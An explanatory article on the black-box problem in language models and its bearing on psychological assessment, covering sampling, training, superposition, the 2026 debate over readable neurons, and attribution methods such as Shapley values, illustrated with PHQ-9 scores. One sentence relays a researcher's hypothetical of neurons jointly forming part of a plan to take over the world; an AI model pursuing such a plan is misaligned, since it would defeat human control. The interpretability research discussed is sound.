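# The black-box problem in generative language models and what it means for psychological assessment

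## What does it mean to call a language model a black box?

A generative language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. Critics and researchers often call these models black boxes, an engineering term for a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are hidden. The term fits language models only loosely, because their developers can look up every number inside them. Still, nobody can give a complete and checkable account of how those numbers lead to a particular answer.

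Some psychologists now use language models to help score, interpret and write up assessments. The black-box problem matters to them because they have to be able to justify an assessment's conclusions to the people it affects.

### The same score by two routes

The PHQ-9 is a short questionnaire that clinicians use to gauge how severe a person's depression is. It has nine questions about how often problems such as poor sleep or low mood have troubled the person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. A patient who answers 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0 scores 16, which clinicians label moderately severe (15 to 19). If the patient says that the 3 for sleep should have been a 2, the total drops to 15. Anyone can check how the answers produced the score, though not why the patient chose a 3 in the first place.

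Now suppose that the patient never fills in the questionnaire. Instead, a psychologist records an interview, gives the transcript to a language model and asks it to estimate the patient's score on the same scale. The model returns 16. The number looks the same and may be right, but there are no questionnaire answers that anyone can add up to check it.

Demszky, Yang and colleagues proposed this sort of task in *Using large language models in psychology* (2023), a survey of possible applications in their field. They suggested that a model could rate, for example on a scale of 1 to 10, how strongly a text expresses fear, a sense of belonging or suicide risk. As a demonstration, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a worried sentence from a college applicant and asked what the writer was probably feeling. The model answered fear, doubt and insecurity. They added that every application they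 listed would need testing and validation first. *Large Language Models for Psychological Assessment*, an overview for psychological scientists, treats such scoring as a supplement to questionnaires that people fill in about themselves.

Other uses are closer to interpretation and report writing. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, a body for the authorities that license psychologists, lists several in *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*: outlining clinical notes, summarising information, finding themes across a person's records and making reports easier to read.

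### How many psychologists use these tools

In the American Psychological Association's (APA) 2025 survey, 56% of the psychologists who responded used AI tools in their practices, up from 29% a year earlier. Nearly a third used them monthly, more than double the earlier share. These figures come from a public radio report, KIOS's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds* (2025), and we can learn little about scoring from them. Vaile Wright, a senior director at the APA, told the reporter that most psychologists who use AI use it for emails, homework assignments for patients, perhaps some report writing, and automatic note-taking.

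A second American survey, conducted by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists in October 2025 with 528 psychologists, had similar results. According to Find Psychologist's *5 Ways Your Therapist is Using AI*, 57% had used AI in their practice during the previous six months, and 51.4% of those users, or about 29% of all respondents, relied on it daily or weekly. Only 20% said they trusted AI. The register's own report, *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), adds that 13.3% of active users had entered protected health information into an AI tool, a category that would normally include an identifiable interview transcript.

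Sweden looks much the same. In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) analysed 1,077 responses from January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 30.5% used generative AI at work daily or weekly, and more than a third had never used it at work. The most common professional use was looking things up and checking facts. Respondents rated their general digital skills as high and their generative AI skills as lower.

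These surveys show that a large minority of psychologists already use the tools every week, for tasks ranging from emails to reports, but none shows how often a model's estimate is recorded as a score in a patient's file.

### From transcript to number

The route from the transcript to the 16 is a fixed sequence of calculations, and engineers know every step of it.

First, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows how a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything on their own, and the identifiers work like catalogue numbers.

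The model then replaces each identifier with a list of numbers, often thousands long. Keller and Eisenmann suggest thinking of this list as a record of what the token might mean. At this stage, "bat" has the same list whether the text is about baseball or caves.

Next the lists pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer does two things:

- An attention step works out, for every token, how much weight to give to each token before it, and mixes information from those earlier tokens into the list in these proportions. If "baseball" came earlier, the list for "bat" may lose what it held about animals. In the interview, "down" ends up with a different list in "I have been really down" than in "I sat down".
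- A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. It multiplies the numbers in the list by other numbers that the model has stored, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function.

The stored numbers are the model's parameters, and they stay the same whichever transcript the psychologist supplies. The numbers the layers compute from the transcript are activations, and they differ for every input.

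After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns those scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of these results for all tokens.

Suppose the model has just written "Estimated total:" and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. The token "16" has a score of 3, "15" has 2 and "14" has 1. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

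In this example, about one run in eleven would print 14, which falls in the milder band that clinicians call moderate. Many systems let the user turn off the random draw so that the software always picks the most probable token. The psychologist would then see 16 on every run, with no sign that 14 had been possible.

No step in this design identifies nine symptoms and adds them up. The parameters may have come to do something like that, or they may do something quite different, such as matching the patient's general tone to tones that often accompany high scores. The psychologist could ask the model to write out nine separate answers before the total, and anyone could then check the addition, but the model would still produce each answer by the same process it used to produce the 16 on its own.

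### What engineers decide and what they leave to training

Training sets the model's parameters, so no engineer chooses them by hand. In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of real text and predicts the next token. Demszky and colleagues describe this to psychologists as a massive system of non-linear regression equations, with the text so far as the predictor and the missing words as the outcome. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error, and the process repeats until the error is small enough.

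The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 67% for the right token gives an error of about 0.4, and 24% gives about 1.4. For every parameter, an algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

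A second phase makes the model more useful in conversation. Engineers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. Human raters also judge its outputs, and another round of training makes the outputs they preferred more likely. The raters do not specify how the model should produce those outputs.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose the layers, the training text and the measure of error. They do not write a rule that links early waking or flat speech to a higher depression score. If a model has such a rule, it developed during training because it helped the model predict text or produce answers that raters preferred.

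Demszky and colleagues had GPT-3 write a conversation between a stressed college applicant and an adviser. The adviser recommended breaks, self-care and less stress, but Demszky and colleagues point to research in which the body's stress response also helps people to perform. Nobody had programmed the model to treat stress as purely harmful; it had learned this common attitude from its training text. A model that estimates depression could learn popular beliefs about how depressed people talk in the same way, and a plausible score would not reveal them.

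Research on false beliefs shows how hard it is to establish what a language model has learned by giving it a test, as psychologists do with people. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to work out what the character believes is inside. Keller and Eisenmann review a series of such experiments. GPT-4 did as well as humans on established tasks of this type, but those tasks had probably been in its training text, so it might have reproduced familiar wording. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, often failed the altered one. When Pi and colleagues explained to the models what a transparent bag allows a person to see, many of the errors disappeared, so the failures had not proved that the model was unable to keep track of beliefs.

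So the same right answer could come from a model that memorised the phrasing or from one that has some ability to represent beliefs but understands bags poorly. The models in these experiments are old and newer ones may well do better, but a better score would not settle which explanation is right. Keller and Eisenmann also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a model trained to predict the next token can only have memorised patterns, because a simple training goal can produce a complicated procedure.

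### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

Here, a system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge needed to understand why it produced an output, so opacity varies from person to person. Jenna Burrell's influential article on machine learning, *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), traced opacity to three sources, all of which can affect a psychologist reading a transcript.

One reason a language model can be a black box is deliberate secrecy. If a psychologist uses a commercial service, the company may withhold the model's parameters, its training text and the instructions the company adds to each request. Disclosure would solve this problem, at least for people able to use the information.

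A language model can also be a black box to people who lack technical expertise. A psychologist who has the full code may be unable to read it. Clarke reports in *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving 'harmful' mental health advice* that one practitioner in a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists was worried about "not understanding exactly what AI does, how it works". Training and colleagues who know the field help with this.

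Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the mismatch between how machine learning works, adjusting huge numbers of quantities together, and how people reason. Disclosing the model or having a computing degree doesn't remove this mismatch, and even the engineers who built the model face it.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of how programmers implemented it in code, and knowledge of how the code ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Since full transparency may be out of reach, she advises seeking whichever of these the task requires.

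The distinction is useful to a psychologist who doubts the score of 16. If she suspects that the software cut off the last ten minutes of the interview, she needs a record of the run. If she suspects a programming error in how the system extracts the number from the model's reply, she needs the code. To know whether the model treats a patient's dry humour as a sign of good spirits, she would need the algorithm, meaning the general procedure by which the model gets from what people say to a severity score. The published design of the layers does not supply this procedure, because it describes how the model multiplies and adds, which is the same for a model that handles humour well and one that handles it badly.

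### When every parameter is public

Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. A clinic could install such a model on its own computer, switch off the random draw and save every activation, which would remove the secrecy. It could hire a specialist to supply the missing expertise. The clinic would then have the code and a complete record of the run, and it could repeat the calculation and get 16 again.

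It would still be unclear why the language model answered 16 and not 12. A simple formula fitted to patient data, by contrast, might start with 4 points, add 1.5 for every night of poor sleep in the past week, and add 3 if the patient has lost interest in things. Six bad nights and a loss of interest would give 16. This may be a poor formula, but each number in it stands for something. A reader can see that sleep contributed nine points and can object that the patient is sleeping badly because of a newborn baby.

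The record from the language model would consist of billions of entries like "0.113 multiplied by −0.027", all correct but none labelled with a concept such as "sleep" or "hopelessness". The model's size adds to the difficulty. At one parameter a second, reading through a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would take more than 250 years. A long record can still be readable if each entry means something, as in a telephone directory, but single parameters generally have no such meaning. Single activations often have none either, possibly because models store several concepts in overlapping patterns, a hypothesis called superposition.

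Keller and Eisenmann note that the hardware follows simple rules, the calculation is well defined, and engineers set the training goal themselves, yet people fail to predict many of the model's abilities from this information.

Researchers have learned something about how language models work by examining their internal activity. According to Barez and colleagues, several teams in 2015 and 2016 inspected individual neurons, the units whose activations a researcher can record, in an older type of language network. Some neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation, although nobody had programmed the networks to do so. Later work found interpretable structure in far larger models. Barez and colleagues still see an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and they say it could widen as models grow.

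## Why are the patterns a model learns hard for people to read?

If a clinic saved every parameter and activation behind the score of 16, it would have a complete record, but almost nothing in it would be labeled. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the labels are so hard to add. The best known is superposition, the hypothesis that concepts overlap inside the model, which shaped much of the research on language models after 2022. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish the hypothesis argued that the field had misread the evidence.

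### The number of parts

Model size is the most obvious cause. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, puts newer models at millions of neurons and trillions of parameters.

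A model's size can't be the whole explanation, because its patterns can remain hard to read even when software does much of the inspecting. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons automatically. Even by its loosest measure, the project could interpret only about 1.7% of them.

### Concepts and neurons don't pair up

A network can spread a concept, such as poor sleep or guilt, over several neurons. This makes the model much harder for people to read than it would be if each concept had its own neuron. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of spreading concepts this way to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986.

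In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With three neurons, using pairs represents no more concepts than using one neuron per concept, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. However, neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs, so someone who watches only that neuron can't tell which is present.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In the standard example, a single neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron when it concluded that single neurons are a poor unit for understanding a network.

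Models also represent some concepts in shapes that no single neuron could show. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes studies in which models stored the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a loop. Like a place on a map, each point needs at least two coordinates, and one neuron can give only one of them.

### The same words in different surroundings

A neuron's activation also depends on the preceding text. "I can't go on" might strongly activate a neuron in an interview about illness and barely affect it in a runner's account of a marathon. A researcher who collected only the words that activate the neuron would miss this.

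*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that neurons that depend on context exist even in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a very small language model. Some parts of that layer's attention step behave steadily as long as the general type of text stays the same, so the study could replace their combined output with a simple weighted summary of the surrounding text. Using the model's parameters and one sample text, it found hundreds of neurons that respond to broad properties of the context, including some that had not activated on the sample. Such neurons are harder to label, but this result suggests that researchers can sometimes work out how they depend on context.

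### Rules that people would not choose

A model can also learn a rule that works on its training data but that no person would think to look for. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image model that distinguished frying pans from woks. It used their shape, as a person would, but it also treated noodles as a sign of a wok. Researchers fooled the model 45% of the time by adding noodles to the corner of a picture.

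Similarly, suppose most interview transcripts in the training text that mark pauses as "(...)" came from psychiatric clinics. The model might then give higher depression scores to any transcript that marks pauses this way. A psychologist looking for symptoms in the model's activity would have no reason to check for typing habits.

Other learned patterns make sense but have no name. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. Most people know that feeling, but it would not be on a researcher's list of ordinary concepts. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of characters from web addresses and to some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

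### How superposition would work

Elhage and colleagues set out the modern account of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained networks small enough to draw on a sheet of paper. In one experiment, each input was a list of five numbers, which stood for how strongly five features were present. The network had to compress the five numbers into two and then rebuild all five:

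h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the original list, h is the compressed pair and x′ is the reconstruction. The parameters in W give each feature a direction in a plane. To rebuild a feature, the network measures how far h points in that feature's direction and adds a constant from b. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduced the squared differences between x and x′, with some features counting more than others.

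The network stored more features when each one appeared less often. If all five were present in every input, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. If each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced 72 degrees apart around the plane like the corners of a pentagon.

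Five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere. For directions of length 1, the interference between two of them equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbours (cos 72°) and −0.81 for directions two steps apart (cos 144°). The table shows the values the network would compute, before applying b and ReLU, if the five features were interview topics placed around the pentagon in the order listed.

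| Topics present | Sleep | Football | Guilt | Work | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sleep and guilt | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single topic causes little trouble because ReLU removes the negative values, and a small constant in b can cancel the 0.31s, though this also weakens the signal for sleep. But when the patient talks about both sleep and guilt, the strongest reading is for football, which nobody mentioned. The two directions add up to exactly the point that a faint mention of football would produce, so the network can't tell these cases apart. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same risk for a pair of neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple".

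Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rare. If each of the five topics appears independently in 10% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 8% of inputs. If each appears in half of inputs, two or more appear together in about 81%, and the network would be wrong too often.

The pentagon also shows how superposition could produce polysemantic neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation equals the horizontal position in the plane, and sleep points along the horizontal axis. The activation would be 1 for sleep, 0.31 for football or food, and −0.81 for guilt or work. The neuron would respond to all five topics only because of where their directions happened to fall.

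Larger models have room for many more directions that barely overlap. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, which is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but 100,000 random directions would form about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of those pairs would overlap by more than 0.1.

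The small overlaps still add up. If 40 other features are active at full strength, together they typically shift any one reading by about √40/64, or 0.1, compared with a true signal of 1. With 4,000 active features, the shift is about 1, as large as the signal itself. A model could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once. Language seems to meet this condition, since most texts cover only a small share of possible topics.

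This shows that superposition is possible and that small networks learn it under the right conditions. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy experiments and how often each appeared, and nobody has a list of the features in a language model or their frequencies. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues summarized the toy results as a range, from common, important features that get their own neurons to rarer ones that share them. They then searched real language models and found clear examples of both. It remained unclear how much of a full-scale model works in each way.

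Many researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. They then studied those features instead of neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers had mistaken ordinary generalisation for superposition. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models.

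When he looked at the old images again, he noticed that cat faces and the fronts of cars share a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. On this reading, cats and cars activate the same neuron because both contain a V shape.

Cammarata also blames Inception v1's design. In the original model, he and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He made standard improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. According to the superposition account, the smaller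 networks should instead pack unrelated things into the same neuron.

He proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns new patterns during training by building on those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find the combination arbitrary.

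The evidence from Inception v1 is directly relevant to the example that persuaded many researchers. But Inception v1 is an image model from 2014, and psychologists are asking about language models.

### What the 90% counts

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

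A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. In models like this one, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs. One sum works like a gate and largely determines whether the neuron is on. The neuron multiplies the gate's output by the other sum, which can be positive or negative, so its activation can be strongly positive for some texts and strongly negative for others. The audit counts the two ends separately, which gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each end, and those two jobs could still differ.

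Cammarata says the share also depends on the layer, on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what the rater regards as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The software that judged the contexts also made mistakes. It used only the text before each activation, so it listed some of the Titanic neuron's responses as unrelated when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, counting strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He offers all these numbers as rough guides.

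The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, as Mowshowitz points out, because the two figures come from different models and methods. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata used modern AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model from his 2023 project. He now judges that about 70% of them have one main meaning. Sampling error would shift this figure by only about four percentage points either way, but it is much less certain that another rater would accept the same meanings.

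### Objections and later evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this problem. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought the essay's standard for a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him.

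How strict the standard for a single meaning should be depends on how people want to use the label. A neuron might respond to early waking, night shifts and newborn babies. "Being awake at night" fairly describes all three, so someone mapping the network could reasonably count it as one meaning. But a psychologist may need to distinguish early waking from being woken by a newborn baby to tell whether a patient has a symptom.

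Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that the field understands under 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

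Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This is a more modest claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes.

The promised technical companion came out on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their paper is not a direct check of the 90%. They report three main results:

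- For each input, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main part of the feed-forward steps. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.
- They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". The majority of neurons had either a single mode or one that far outweighed the others in its effects.
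- AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model, given only the description, could tell whether the neuron would activate on a passage with 95% accuracy.

The third result is a better kind of test than asking whether a description sounds right, because a wrong description should lead to wrong predictions. But the 95% comes from comparisons with random text. A passage about depression is much easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about grief, and a depression score depends on the harder distinction.

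In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values guessed from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their descriptions also explain strong activations better than weak ones.

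Researchers outside Goodfire have reached partly similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description based on neurons can be as compact as one based on sparse autoencoder features. In one grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a small Llama model responds both to a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to one about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated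 concepts at the same time.

Together, these studies make it likely that neurons in current language models are much more readable than researchers believed in 2023. They don't rule out superposition, because a neuron may add one concept at a time and still serve different functions in different texts, as we would expect if rare features share space. The studies also used models with public parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum contributor testingthewaters welcomed the Goodfire work but noted that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods carry over to models with secret designs. Many psychologists would be using such a model.

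### Readable neurons and an unreadable score

If Cammarata is right and researchers eventually label every neuron correctly, the psychologist could look up which neurons were active when the model produced 16. She would still be far from knowing why the model produced it.

A list of all the activations that affect a score would be very long. If 7.8% of activations matter, as in the test by Tigges and colleagues, a model with a million neurons would have 78,000 relevant activations for every token, and an interview has thousands of tokens. A few of these activations might account for most of the score, or thousands of neurons might each shift it by a hundredth of a point. In the second case, a complete explanation would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out most of what produced the score.

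The weak activations could matter too. A 2.9% rise in prediction error is small, but it is an average over a large amount of text and doesn't rule out a change in one patient's score. A drop of two points, from 16 to 14, would move this patient from moderately severe to moderate depression.

The psychologist also can't tell from the labels how neurons work together. Imagine that one neuron responds to poor sleep and another to a newborn baby. The model might add two points for poor sleep but none when the baby neuron is also active. That rule would be sensible, but it isn't in either label. To find it, a researcher has to trace the connections between the neurons, which form what is called a circuit. Hindustan Times reports a more alarming example from Nanda, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active.

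Shone and Dunlap found a similar difficulty with facts. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could understand each one, but no single neuron held the fact.

Neurons are also only part of the calculation. They belong to the feed-forward step, while the attention step determines how much information from each part of the interview reaches them. If the patient says her brother has lost all hope, a neuron correctly labelled "hopelessness" might become active, but the label does not show whether the model has treated the hopelessness as hers or her brother's. That depends on how attention combined the words. OpenAI's earlier paper on image models, *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, warned that looking at neurons one by one cannot fully document what a model does.

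A neuron with a good label can still be a poor measure of what the label describes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen for their meaning to detect harmful text. They generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron labelled "hopelessness" might likewise fail to activate for some patients who have lost hope and activate for others who are only quoting a sad song.

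Readable neurons could still help the psychologist, especially in finding bad reasons for a score. If the neurons with the most influence on the score of 16 responded to how the transcriber types pauses, she would have good grounds to reject it, even if she never learned what else contributed to it.

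## Can we tell which words in the input produced an answer?

A psychologist who suspects that the transcriber's typing habits raised the score of 16 can test this without examining the model's internals. She can delete the pause marks, run the model again and see whether the score changes. Several methods build on this idea by giving each part of the input an attribution, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Attributions are attractive for assessment because they are short and point to the patient's own words, but they are easy to misread.

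### Deleting one phrase at a time

Suppose the psychologist wants to know how much the phrases "I barely sleep" and "I don't see the point" affected the answer. She switches off the random draw and runs the model on four versions of the transcript.

| Phrases left in | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| "I barely sleep" only | 8 |
| "I don't see the point" only | 13 |
| Both | 16 |

The simplest method deletes one phrase at a time from the transcript and measures how much the score changes. Deleting "I barely sleep" lowers the score from 16 to 13, so that phrase gets 3 points. Deleting only "I don't see the point" lowers it from 16 to 8, so that phrase gets 8. These add up to 11, but the two phrases together raised the score by 12. The totals differ because each phrase adds one point less when the other is present, and this method measures each phrase only with the other present.

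The problem gets worse when sentences overlap more. If the patient had also said "I'm awake most of the night", deleting either sentence about sleep might leave the score at 16. Both sentences would then get an importance of zero, even if the model relied heavily on the information they share.

### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with overlap by averaging over every combination of phrases. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply them to language models. The value for phrase i is:

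φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of phrases, and S is a set of phrases that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the phrases in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the model's score when only the phrases in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in the score when i is added. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty set.

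With two phrases there are only two orders, and each has a weight of ½:

φ("I barely sleep") = ½(8 − 4) + ½(16 − 13) = 3.5

φ("I don't see the point") = ½(13 − 4) + ½(16 − 8) = 8.5

The two values add up to 12, the rise from 4 to 16. Shapley values always add up to the total change in score if the model gives the same text the same score every time. They also give equal credit to phrases that have equal effects in every combination, and no credit to a phrase that never changes the score.

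The drawback is the number of runs, which doubles with each added phrase. Two phrases need four versions of the transcript, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million, so SHAP, a popular set of methods based on Shapley values, often estimates these values from a sample of combinations. Naudot and colleagues tested other shortcuts on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which they asked to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. Deleting one symptom at a time was fast, but how closely it matched the full calculation varied with the number of symptoms. Trying all combinations within a moving window of three symptoms matched it more consistently and was still much faster.

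Random variation in the model's answers can also make the attributions add up to the wrong total. Suppose the model returns 8 for "I barely sleep" alone on one run and 7 on the next. If the software uses the 8 for the first phrase and the 7 for the second, the attributions become 3.5 and 9, which add up to 12.5. Naudot and colleagues show that storing one answer for each version and reusing it corrects the sum, but they warn that this can also make the model look less random than it is.

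### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the model with a simple formula that gives similar outputs for inputs close to the original. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The software creates altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each and fits a linear formula to the results. Copies that resemble the original count more, and the method favours formulas with few terms so that people can read them.

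In the two-phrase case, suppose the full transcript has a weight of 1, each version with one phrase missing has ½, and the version with neither has ¼. The best-fitting formula then starts at about 4.4 and adds 3.3 for "I barely sleep" and 8.3 for "I don't see the point". Other weights would give slightly different numbers. One form of SHAP fits the same kind of formula but chooses the weights so that the results are Shapley values.

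Integrated gradients work with the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, so the software needs access to the model's calculations. Users of commercial services generally don't have this. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as lists of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way, it measures how quickly the output f changes with each number:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

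The attributions for all the numbers add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Adding the attributions for one token's numbers gives that token's share of that difference.

However, the points along the line do not correspond to any text. Let s and p run from 0 to 1 as the software gradually switches on the sleep phrase and the other phrase. The formulas 4 + 4s + 9p − sp and 4 + 4s + 9p − s²p both give the four scores in the first table. Integrated gradients assign 3.5 to the sleep phrase and 8.5 to the other under the first formula, but about 3.3 and 8.7 under the second. The attributions differ because the formulas give different scores for partly present phrases, which no patient could say.

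### What the 3.5 and the 8.5 mean

The two Shapley values support the claim that "I don't see the point" raised this model's estimate more than "I barely sleep" did in this transcript, given how the psychologist removed the two phrases.

The Shapley values depend on how she removes a phrase. Suppose she replaces "I barely sleep" with "I sleep well" instead of deleting it, and the model returns 2 without the other phrase and 11 with it. The Shapley value for the sleep phrase rises to 5.5 and the other stays at 8.5, although the patient, the model and the score of 16 are unchanged. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how a language model forms views about inflation, instead counted a piece of information in the prompt as absent when it had an average value, so the text never had a gap. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from their survey, *Local Additive Feature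 Attribution*, that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want researchers to report such choices along with the results.

An attribution is not a finding about the patient, so the 3.5 doesn't measure how badly she sleeps or explain why. If she never mentions a symptom, no phrase can receive points for it, though she may still have it. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about measuring symptoms from open-ended text in general. The method also divides up the score in the same way whether or not the score is correct. If the patient's true score were 6, the phrases would still receive 3.5 and 8.5.

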